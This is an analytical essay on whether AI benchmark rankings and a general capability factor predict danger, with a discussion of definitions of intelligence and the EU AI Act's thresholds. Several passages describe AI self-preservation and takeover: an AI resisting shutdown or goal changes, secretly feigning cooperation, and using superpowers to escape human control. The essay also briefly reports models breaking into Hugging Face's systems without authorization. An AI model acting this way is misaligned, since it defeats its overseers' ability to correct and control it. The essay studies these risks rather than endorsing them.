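The six models in the table show how release dates alone can produce a general factor. Suppose that A, B and C came out in March 2025 and D, E and F in March 2026. Every newer model beats every older one on every test, and this accounts for the entire first component. Within each year, any two tests have a negative correlation of −0.5, because the best model at maths is the worst at biology, the best at biology is the worst at coding, and the best at coding is the worst at maths. The first component would not help a buyer choose between D, E and F, because it gives all three the same score even though they differ by up to 20 points on every test.

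Among real models, capability follows release date almost this closely. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.88 between the two across 757 models. Epoch warns that models released far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark, which raises the correlations it found between benchmarks. One of its benchmarks, METR Time Horizons, has results for models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks* reports a similar problem with grouping benchmarks by the skills they measure. It filled in missing scores with the average, and the benchmarks ended up grouped by their release dates.

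The usual remedy is to predict each score from the model's release date and analyse only the remainder, which is how much better or worse the model did than others of its time. Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations between the benchmarks remained positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the variation that the tests have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, though the 95 per cent interval for that change is wide, running from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. Even so, both results suggest that release date explains part of the general factor but leaves a substantial part unexplained.

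The general factor that remains after removing the effect of release date may still be weak evidence about the leading models. Developers often release a large model and a small, cheap one at about the same time, and the large one is usually better at everything. Zhu's sample also includes the same model at different effort settings, and more effort usually raises all the scores. These differences can produce a strong general factor among models released in the same month, even if rival companies' flagship models are each better at different skills.

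Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size. He analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning and language tasks and found a dominant factor with 72 per cent of the shared variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on it. In his preferred analysis, which takes size into account, two large factors replaced it, with 41 and 36 per cent. But his other results suggest that the split came from the S-shaped curve this analysis also uses to convert scores. When he used the curve but left size out, the dominant factor split in almost the same way, into 41 and 37 per cent. When Zhu applied a similar conversion to the newer models, the first factor became larger. Even if the factor does follow size, larger models may simply have more general ability.

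### Whether the factor is weakening

Krakauer mainly argues that the general factor has passed its peak. His data cover 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42 per cent of the possible scores exist. He split the models into four periods and ran a separate analysis of four benchmarks in each. Between March 2023 and March 2024, when most developers were building bigger versions of similar models, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance. It explained 80 per cent from April to September 2024 and 64 per cent after that, when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem at length before they answer, which helps much more with competition maths than with recalling facts.

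The last figure comes from only four models. Krakauer says this is too few to confirm a second factor, and with four models and four tests he couldn't run parallel analysis. Some of these benchmarks were also close to saturated by then, and the small remaining differences were mostly noise, which lowers correlations whether or not models have become more specialised. The better evidence is a fall from 92 to 77 per cent between the second and third periods on five benchmarks, but each period contains only seven models.

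He also concludes that models gain in one area at the expense of another, because seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative after he removed the first component, with an average of −0.24. But removing the general component mostly explains this result, since a model that scores above expectation on some tests must then score below it on others. With five tests that contribute equally, the average correlation would be about −0.25 even if there were no trade-off. The individual correlations are more informative. Scores in competition maths and graduate-level science still rose together, as did scores in simple arithmetic and writing code, which suggests two narrower skills beneath the general one.

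### One ability, or many that developers train together

A general factor summarizes scores but need not be their cause. A stock market index rises when most shares rise, but it doesn't cause them to rise. Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed in 1916 that positive correlations can arise without any general ability. If there are 100 small, unrelated skills and each test draws on 60 of them at random, two tests will share about 36 skills, so their scores will have a correlation of about 0.6 (36 ÷ 60). Principal component analysis would produce a strong first component even though there is no general ability.

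Epoch sets out two possible explanations for why AI models' scores on different tasks rise together, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". On the deep explanation, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it makes the model better at everything. On the contingent explanation, models have many separate abilities that developers must improve separately, and the scores rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers pay for all of that work at once.

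Both explanations predict that newer and more expensive models will score higher on nearly every benchmark, so correlations between ordinary benchmarks can't show which is right. The history of AI has examples of each. AlphaGo played the board game Go better than any person and could do nothing else. Early language models were trained only to predict the next word of text from the web, but overtook specialised systems at many language tasks.

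The argument that useful and dangerous skills overlap is strongest if one general ability lies behind the scores, because training a model to write better software would then also make it better at planning an attack with a pathogen. If the scores instead rise together because developers train for each skill, a model gets better at biology only when someone trains it for that or for something close to it. A high rank would then be poor evidence of abilities that developers have no reason to train, though still good evidence of the ones they sell.

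Epoch takes Claudiness as a little evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding and agentic work and its models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. Epoch gives more weight to the large sums that developers spend on specialised training data, which would be a strange use of money if one general ability explained all the scores. But Epoch admits that training on specialised data might also improve performance on unrelated tasks.

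A better test is to find a task that developers have not trained for and see whether models with high general scores do well on it. They should if the deep explanation is right, whereas the contingent explanation predicts little or no connection. Release dates are less of a problem here than elsewhere, because newer models getting better at something nobody trained them to do is itself a sign of general ability. But outsiders would have difficulty running this test, because they don't know what is in the training data.

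Epoch has since built a benchmark that comes close to this, using an obscure card-based board game called Earthborne Rangers. Models play the same part of the game ten times, take notes, and try to complete as many of 21 objectives as they can in the last two rounds. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that scores stayed roughly flat with practice and were far below an expert's 20. Even a guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives. Epoch concluded that AI systems "remain fairly limited by their training distributions", which fits the contingent explanation.

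That conclusion did not last long. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which Epoch then banned. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that frontier models do better on average than the median person and occasionally match the best. In one setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten rounds instead of two, so at least some of its skill came from practice. This is some evidence for the deep explanation, but it is not decisive, because developers may have trained their models on similar games or on long tasks that require good notes.

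*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a similar test, in which models forecast events in simulated worlds, where they can't have memorised the outcomes. Across 24 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the ECI (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 0.93). A purely contingent explanation doesn't easily account for a correlation this high, unless forecasting draws on statistical skills that developers already train. Most plausibly, training in one area improves others, especially similar ones, and developers also pay to improve many areas separately. Nobody has measured how far this pattern extends to laboratory biology or to deceiving a supervisor.

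### Telling generations apart, and telling rivals apart

Even if one general ability does lie behind the scores, rank on one test can be a poor guide to how rival models compare on another. Suppose that a score on any test is the sum of general ability and a skill specific to that test, and that across all models general ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and each specific skill has one of 5. Two tests then have a correlation of 0.8 (100 ÷ 125), close to the average Zhu measured. The leading models of a single month are much more alike in general ability. If its standard deviation among them is only 2, and the specific skills vary as much as before, the correlation falls to 0.14 (4 ÷ 29).

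If scores follow a bell curve, these numbers mean that a model that beats another on one test also beats it on a second 80 per cent of the time across all models, but only 54 per cent of the time among the leaders, which is barely better than a coin toss. So a general factor can account for most of the variation in scores across all models and still be almost useless for predicting which of two current flagships is better at a skill that neither has been tested on.

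Zhu's predictions of benchmark scores show how much a single number leaves out. He withheld each of four tests of paid professional work or tool use in turn and predicted it from the average of the other 11 benchmarks. The average explained 77 per cent of the variation, which is impressive for one number, and replacing it with three factors raised this to 81 per cent. But the average's typical error was still nearly half a standard deviation of the whole sample, which is less than the usual gap between models a generation apart but often at least as large as the gap between close rivals.

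Which of September's leading models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, was the strongest depended on the task. Epoch found Astra ahead on maths and Fable ahead on software engineering. This split resembles the one Epoch had called Claudiness the year before. Willison noted that, at its launch, Astra was 5 points behind Fable on the Artificial Analysis index and level with its own predecessor. *ForecastBench-Sim* also separates strong models from weak ones, but changing the prompts could move a model by up to 13 places out of 24.

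Risk assessors can infer something from a two-year gap between models. A leading model of 2026 is very probably better than one of 2024 at finding software flaws, because developers have trained models heavily on code throughout that time. It is probably also better at helping with a biological virus, but this inference is weaker because it relies on ability spreading to areas that developers may not have trained. To find out which of two flagship models from the same autumn would help an attacker more, an assessor has to test both on the attack itself or on a safe stand-in for it.

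## What intelligence means in arguments about catastrophe

The third premise of the argument that the top-ranked model is the most dangerous is that a high score reflects the kind of intelligence discussed in arguments about catastrophe. Writers on AI risk use "intelligence" in several senses, and each would need a different test, so a model could rank first in one sense and much lower in another.

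### Success in many environments

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", a definition meant to apply equally to people, animals and machines. They describe any task as an exchange between an agent and its environment. At each step the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and wins a dollar for each correct guess. The player is the agent, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward.

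Their formula adds up an agent's success in every possible environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

- **π** is the agent.
- **E** is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
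- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

An environment with a 3-bit description has a weight of 1/8 and one with a 10-bit description 1/1,024, so a perfect score in the first counts 128 times as much as one in the second. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this use of Occam's razor.

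Because of the formula's weights, an AI system can become more dangerous with little change in its Υ. A bank's defended network, for example, would take an enormously long program to describe, so it has almost no weight, and learning to break into such networks would barely change a system's Υ. Legg and Hutter point out that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very low universal intelligence, lower than a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded. That seems right for a chess computer, but a machine that only broke into networks would also have a low Υ. A very high Υ would still be a warning, because an agent can reach one only by doing well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones.

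Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because no program can always find the shortest description of an environment. Legg and Veness built a working test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). They generated random programs in a very small programming language, treated each program as a game, and averaged an agent's rewards over many games. Short programs turn up more often in random sampling, so simple games get more weight. However, the choice of language affects the result. A language designed for handling lists produces more games about lists, so agents that are good with lists look more intelligent.

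Current rankings partly capture this notion of intelligence. Legg and Hutter require the environment to respond to what the agent does, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Unlike a list of exam questions, Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench-AA, two of the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, meet this condition. But several hundred tasks that customers would pay for are a very narrow sample of all possible environments.

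### Skill at choosing means

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" differently, to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This definition doesn't specify the ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant planner might want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Because the thesis is about what is possible, it gives no reason to think that the top-ranked model has bad goals, but it does mean that people can't infer good goals from a high rank.

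Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, explains why intelligence might be dangerous even when the goal sounds harmless. Agents with very different final goals often have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. An AI whose goal is to count grains of sand can't count if someone turns it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goal, since a version with a different goal would stop counting. According to Bostrom, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons. If he is right, making a system better at planning could make it more likely to resist its developers, even if its goal stays the same.

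A test of this skill would give a model an unfamiliar aim, limited resources and opponents who adapt to its plans, then repeat this with many other aims. Some existing tests measure parts of the skill. The ForecastBench-Sim results suggest that a model's rank is a fairly good guide to how well it predicts, at least in simulated worlds. The office projects in the Artificial Analysis index require planning but include no opponents trying to make the plan fail.

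In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom divides the general skill into six "cognitive superpowers" that an AI seeking control of the world might use. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists each superpower and its use. The last column of the table below gives the nearest match to each among the nine tests in the Artificial Analysis index.

| Superpower | Use to an AI seeking control | Nearest match in the index |
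|---|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Improving itself | Coding tests, indirectly |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals against opposition | Long office projects, without the opposition |
| Social manipulation | Gaining support and escaping human control | None |
| Hacking | Stealing money and hardware, and escaping human control | Some security tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| Technology research | Creating weapons, surveillance or space transport | Science workflows and physics problems |
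| Economic productivity | Earning money to pay for the rest | Office work and business workflows |

The index covers economic productivity best and omits social manipulation. A ranking also compares models with each other, whereas Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The top-ranked model can therefore still be far weaker at strategy than a government.

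*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a 2018 essay, argues that Bostrom switches between three meanings of intelligence: the ability to do most or all of the mental tasks that people can do, a single measurable quantity like IQ, and skill at prediction and planning. According to the essay, the argument that an AI could improve itself faster and faster requires a single quantity that can grow in proportion to its own size. The superpowers Bostrom attributes to a superintelligence require the full range of human abilities, because a good planner may still be poor at language or science. The orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, is most plausible for pure planning skill. An AI with every human mental ability would also be good at reflecting on its goals, and the essay argues that it would be very unlikely to keep pursuing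 an absurd one.

This last point is weak, since many people with a deep knowledge of literature and moral philosophy have had terrible aims. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, answers the other complaint by saying that the argument doesn't depend on treating intelligence as a single quantity. Bostrom allowed that a profile of many abilities could be used instead, and an AI could improve several of them at once. But the criticism applies well to inferences from rankings, because a ranking does reduce intelligence to a single quantity. Someone who moves from a high rank to fears about manipulation or strategy has changed the meaning of "intelligence".

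### Capability, planning and awareness of power

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes his argument depend on three properties, which he defines separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he calls a system with all three an APS system, for "Advanced, Planning, Strategically aware". *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) sets them out as follows:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that, when done at an advanced level, grant significant power in today's world. Examples are scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion.
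- **Agentic planning:** it makes plans and carries them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of how the world works.
- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents with reasonable accuracy what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the world.

Strategic awareness comes in degrees. As a loose standard, Carlsmith suggests that a system has it if it could answer certain questions about as well as a human could, such as what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. It must also use that understanding when it makes plans. An exam can test only the first of these abilities, because a model may explain well why computing power is useful but ignore this in its own work. A better test would set a long task in which extra computing power would help, never mention this, and check whether the model's plan takes it into account.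 Whether a model that sees the advantage would take the extra computing power depends on its tendencies.

Current rankings give some information about the first two properties but hardly any about strategic awareness. They are a mixed guide even to the first. AI has beaten the best mathematicians to famous results, but proving a theorem usually gives little power over anyone.

Rankings that average scores have a further problem, because a strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another. Carlsmith's argument concerns systems that have all three properties. Suppose each property could be scored out of 100. A system with scores of 100, 100 and 0 would have the same average, about 67, as a system that scored 67 on each. The first lacks a required property, so only the second could be an APS system. Raising the first system's zero to 50 might change its danger completely, but its average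 would rise by only 17 points.

### Learning from little experience

François Chollet, the AI researcher who devised the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), and thinks that measuring skill does not capture it. In an interview quoted in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), he calls intelligence a process and skill its output. If two people with the same background play chess equally well, but one reached that level in 50 games and the other in 5,000, the first is more intelligent in this sense. A fair comparison has to allow for each learner's prior knowledge and amount of practice, the range of tasks they can learn, and how different those tasks are from anything they have met before.

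Legg and Hutter agree that quick learning from experience is part of intelligence, but they don't count how little computation a system uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain. The dispute affects which AI systems look impressive. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC-AGI tests differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Legg and Hutter's definition would treat such systems as roughly equal on those tasks, while a strict version of Chollet's would not.

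The first two ARC-AGI tests consist of visual puzzles, each with its own rule to discover. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple games. According to *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a set of permitted actions, but no rules or stated goal. The player has to experiment, work out what counts as winning, and then win. The score depends on action efficiency, which *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) defines as the number of moves a player needs to solve a game on first contact with it. A score of 100 per cent means finishing every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

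AI models could barely play these games in the spring but had mastered them by September. Zeng and colleagues put the best verified score for a frontier model at 0.51 per cent in March, and in May ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave the two models 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78 per cent for the GPT-5.6 models in July, 99.95 per cent for the GPT-6 models in September and 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 in November. GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ because the standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the provider adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. Later models show similar gaps. The standard scores in the table come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), and the other column combines his figures with ARC Prize's list.

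| Model | Standard setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable leads in one column and Astra in the other, so even a single test of one notion of intelligence does not establish which model ranks first.

The test measures efficiency in moves very well. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize set a human baseline by testing about 500 members of the public and taking the median number of actions among those who completed each level. GPT-6 Astra, at its maximum effort setting and with the provider adapter, used fewer actions than this baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It was much less efficient with money. The run cost about $17,000, which would be $173 a game even if it had covered a hundred games, while the human players received roughly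 $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. The score is also not adjusted for the vast amount of text and practice in Astra's training, although Chollet's definition requires an allowance for earlier experience.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore bears mainly on Chollet's notion. It also provides some evidence about the others, because a player has to explore, plan and predict the effects of its actions. But the games have fixed rules and no human opponents to outwit. ARC Prize says that the games lack the complexity of the real world and that mastering them isn't proof of human-level general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) goes further and warns that tests of this kind may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

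A system doesn't need a top-ranked model to do well on these tests. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed an open-weight model to play ARC-AGI-3 offline on a single graphics card in nine hours, and it scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices for the score. Those choices may have made the system better at ARC games without making it a faster learner elsewhere. Either way, someone who judged this model by its general rank would have badly underestimated the complete system.

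Fast learning is relevant to danger because testers can check only the skills a model has when they test it. A model that learns quickly could acquire another skill later, when a user gives it a manual or a defender changes a system's defenses. A fast learner also needs fewer attempts in a cyberattack, so it sets off fewer alarms. But fast learning isn't necessary for danger, because a model that learned the same skill slowly, from millions of training examples, could do just as much harm.

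### Three imaginary systems

Three imaginary AI systems illustrate the differences. The first is an expert that can answer any question but never acts. The second is a mediocre planner that runs as a hundred thousand copies. The third is a brilliant mathematician that can't stick to a plan for a day. The table gives a rough judgement of how each would fare.

| Measure | Expert that only answers | Mediocre planner, 100,000 copies | Mathematician without lasting plans |
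|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking by exam questions | First | Middling | High, especially in maths |
| Artificial Analysis index | At most 40 out of 100 | Middling | Held back by long tasks |
| Legg and Hutter | Low, because it never acts | One copy middling, the group perhaps high | High only where rewards come quickly |
| Bostrom | High | One copy middling, the group perhaps high | Low on long plans |
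| Carlsmith | Not an APS system | Perhaps one as a group | Probably not an APS system |
| Chollet | Unclear, since it may know everything already | One copy middling, the group unclear | Possibly high |

The expert would win any contest made up of questions. But on the current Artificial Analysis index, five tests that make up 60 per cent of the score involve working on projects, software or a computer. If the expert did none of that work, it would score only 40 points even with perfect answers on the other four tests, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Legg and Hutter would also rate it low, because they think intelligence is "of no practical consequence" unless the agent actively pursues a goal.

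Yet the expert could be extremely dangerous in the hands of someone who does have a goal. Someone planning to build a weapon would no longer need expertise of their own, although they would still need materials and a laboratory. The expert's inability to act would also be easy to get around on a computer. A short program could prompt it for a command, run the command, return the result and repeat. Together, the expert and the program would be a very capable agent.

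A mediocre AI planner would not stand out in any ranking, because rankings score one system at a time and leave out how many copies someone can afford to run. Working at human speed around the clock, a hundred thousand copies would do as many hours of work as 420,000 people with 40-hour weeks. Running many copies can also make up for lack of skill. If each copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way into a network, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of the hundred thousand succeeds is 99.995 per cent.

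Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a hundred thousand attempts may amount to far fewer independent ones. Someone also has to recognise the attempt that worked. This is easy for a break-in, but a wrong laboratory protocol may look fine until the experiment fails. And if a task needs an idea that none of the copies can have, more copies won't help. Even so, the group of copies is the most worrying of the three systems for loss of control, because it is the only one that can carry out long plans by itself. It would meet Carlsmith's definition if it outperformed the best humans at something that grants power and if its plans took account of power.

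GPT-5.6 Sol is a close real-life counterpart to the mathematician. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes the company's puzzlement that the model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but did badly at ARC-AGI-3's simple games. This was partly because of the software used to run the model. When OpenAI let the model retain its reasoning and condense long histories, its score tripled. Zeng and colleagues used software that had models write out each game's rules as a program and test them. With this software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent in ordinary use.

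A model that seems unable to keep track of a plan may only need a better way to keep notes, which outsiders can supply without retraining it. A risk assessor who relied on this weakness as a safeguard could find it gone within weeks. Even without better notes, a model that is good at mathematics but poor at planning could be dangerous if people did the planning and used it for the hard steps in AI research.

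The imaginary expert raises the most concern about misuse, the planner about loss of control, and the mathematician about the automation of AI research. Ranking them by their scores on exam questions would put the expert first and the planner last, so the ranking would be most misleading about loss of control.

### Intelligence and power

A system could be highly intelligent in any of these senses and still have little power to change the world. *Superintelligence 8* quotes an objection of this kind from the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom had argued that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans vastly more powerful than other animals. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans evolved had no such effect. Bostrom expects the gap between a supercomputer and people to be like the gap between people and mice, but Davis asks whether it might be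 more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse.

Katja Grace's 2022 essay "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case" argues that human power comes largely from what people share and build together. People 20,000 years ago had much the same brains as people today, but they had no writing, medicine or electricity. An AI that outthinks any individual has therefore not yet outmatched a society with armies, laboratories and centuries of stored knowledge. This objection is a good reason to reject comparisons between an AI and a single person, but a weaker reason for comfort, because AI models learn from the same stored knowledge and their copies can share discoveries faster than people can.

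The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a related case in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They argue that we should worry about power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and that people have always used technology to get more of it. An AI acting alone should therefore be compared with people who have AI tools of their own. They also expect that AI can do little better than trained people at some of the most important tasks, such as forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests. On this view, an AI gains dangerous power mainly when people give it access and authority, which they can choose not to do.

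The usual reply is that an intelligent AI could use some skills to gain power without anyone's permission. Research can produce new technology, persuasion can win people's money and cooperation, and hacking can gain control of computers. Hacking is the most convincing example, because OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July without authorization. Research is less convincing, since someone still has to build and test what the AI designs. Persuasion is hard to judge from rankings, which don't measure it.

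An AI may not keep the power it gains this way. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one reader feared that a brilliant trading program could gather a large share of the world's wealth. Another answered that governments would close the stock markets before letting one trader become so dominant. That would work only if people noticed in time and could agree to act, which is why Bostrom's takeover scenario has the AI prepare in secret for a long time while pretending to cooperate.

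The definition of intelligence determines which premise the objection threatens. If intelligence means skill at prediction and planning, as Bostrom defines it, the objection threatens the fourth premise, that more of it brings a model closer to dangerous skills. If it means what Carlsmith calls advanced capability, the objection doesn't apply, because he includes only tasks that grant power. The third premise is then the weak one, since most of what rankings test gives a model little power over anyone. Someone who wants to argue from rank to danger has to keep to one definition. Under Bostrom's, they must show that good planners become good hackers, persuaders or weapons researchers. They need test results for those skills if they use Carlsmith's, and a general ranking mostly leaves these out.

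## Being ahead of other models and crossing a danger threshold

The fourth premise of the argument that the top-ranked model is the most dangerous is that more intelligence brings a model closer to dangerous skills. Even if this is true, it doesn't show how close the best model has come. A ranking compares models with each other, but a threat model requires an absolute test of whether a given model, or someone using it, can complete a particular step towards a particular harm. The top-ranked model may fail that test, and if models are stronger overall, even the seventh-ranked one may pass it.

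### Four combinations

Both the leading model and the models behind it can be above or below a danger threshold. The invented example below includes all four combinations. Over two years, eight developers each release a newer model, and their places in a general ranking stay the same. Testers also score every model on one dangerous skill. They set the threshold at 60 points because a model with that score would give a novice enough help to complete the task.

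| Place in general ranking | Dangerous skill, first year | Dangerous skill, two years later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 88 |
| 2 | 51 | 79 |
| 3 | 40 | 84 |
| 4 | 42 | 71 |
| 5 | 35 | 74 |
| 6 | 30 | 58 |
| 7 | 33 | 66 |
| 8 | 22 | 52 |

In the first year, all the models are below the threshold, including the leader. Two years later, the leader and five other models are above it, including the one in seventh place, while the models in sixth and eighth place are still below. Assuming that the top-ranked model must be dangerous would have raised a false alarm in the first year, and inspecting only the leader two years later would have missed five other dangerous models.

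General ability and the dangerous skill rise together in this example, so the fourth premise holds throughout. But the premise doesn't establish how far the skill still is from the danger threshold.

The leader's results are still useful as a forecast. If the scores rose steadily, the leading developer crossed the threshold after about seven months and the developer in seventh place crossed it about a year later. A government that tested the leader's model would have had about a year to prepare before many companies sold models with the same skill.

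### The relative standard in European law

The European Union's AI Act uses a relative standard. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning large-scale risk that is specific to "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This definition does not refer to weapons, attacks or any other harm.

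The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, sets out two ways for a model to enter this category. It can have high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Or the Commission can designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

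For a designation, Annex XIII of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider seven things:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the computing power used in training;
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences;
- benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and its access to tools;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users there have access;
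- the number of registered end-users.

Only the fifth criterion mainly measures what a model can do. The first three are indirect signs of ability, and the last two measure how many people a failure could affect. The European Commission has said that autonomy or tool use can decide whether a model is designated, which would help it catch a model that gets modest exam scores but works well on its own.

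Lawmakers had a good reason to compare models with the frontier. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act says that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities, and that people may better understand a model's full range of abilities only after it is on the market. The newest and strongest models therefore have the most unknown risks. A relative definition also keeps covering those models without legislators having to pass a new law each year or list every dangerous skill in advance.

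The weakness of the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities is that its threshold rises as the best models improve, even though older capabilities remain dangerous. Suppose the best model of one year can help a novice complete a step towards a weapon, and three years later dozens of cheap models can do the same, but none matches the new leaders. The skill would be far easier to obtain, yet it would no longer count as a high-impact capability. The opposite error is also possible, because the most advanced models meet the definition even in a year when none of them can do anything dangerous.

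The computing threshold has so far stayed at 10^25 operations while the frontier has advanced. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's safety code for these models assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it.

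The old figure therefore works somewhat like an absolute standard, although it measures computing power instead of danger. It keeps covering models that have fallen behind, which is wasteful unless those models can cause harm. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model meets the threshold, and may then contest the presumption by arguing that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end. That argument concerns the model's rank, so a regulator who accepts it should have separate evidence about what the model can do.

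These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Models that were on the market before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The EU's 2026 changes to the Act postponed many rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as in hiring, but left those for general-purpose models on schedule, according to the National Law Review.

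The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, says that companies whose models carry systemic risk had to answer additional questions. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament objected that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results itself.

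### Comparing a new model with one already judged safe

The safety code, part of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, is a voluntary way to comply with the Act. It makes direct use of comparisons between models. A company that signs it can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, for one kind of risk at a time, if three conditions hold:

1. The company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
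2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant quick benchmarks, both of general ability and of skills specific to that risk. The company may disregard a minor increase that adds no material risk.
3. The company knows of no other difference, for instance in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that would materially raise the risk.

The company must leave a margin for measurement error. If the new model qualifies, the company doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators for that risk or publish a summary of its safety report on the model.

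This use of comparison is much safer than inferring danger from top rank. If a model is weaker than a safe one at everything relevant and behaves no worse, it is probably safe too. A model stronger than the safe one may also be safe, because the reference could have been far below the threshold. The code also avoids averages, so a model that clearly beats the reference on one biology benchmark fails the second condition for biological risk if the gain adds material risk, even if it would rank tenth overall.

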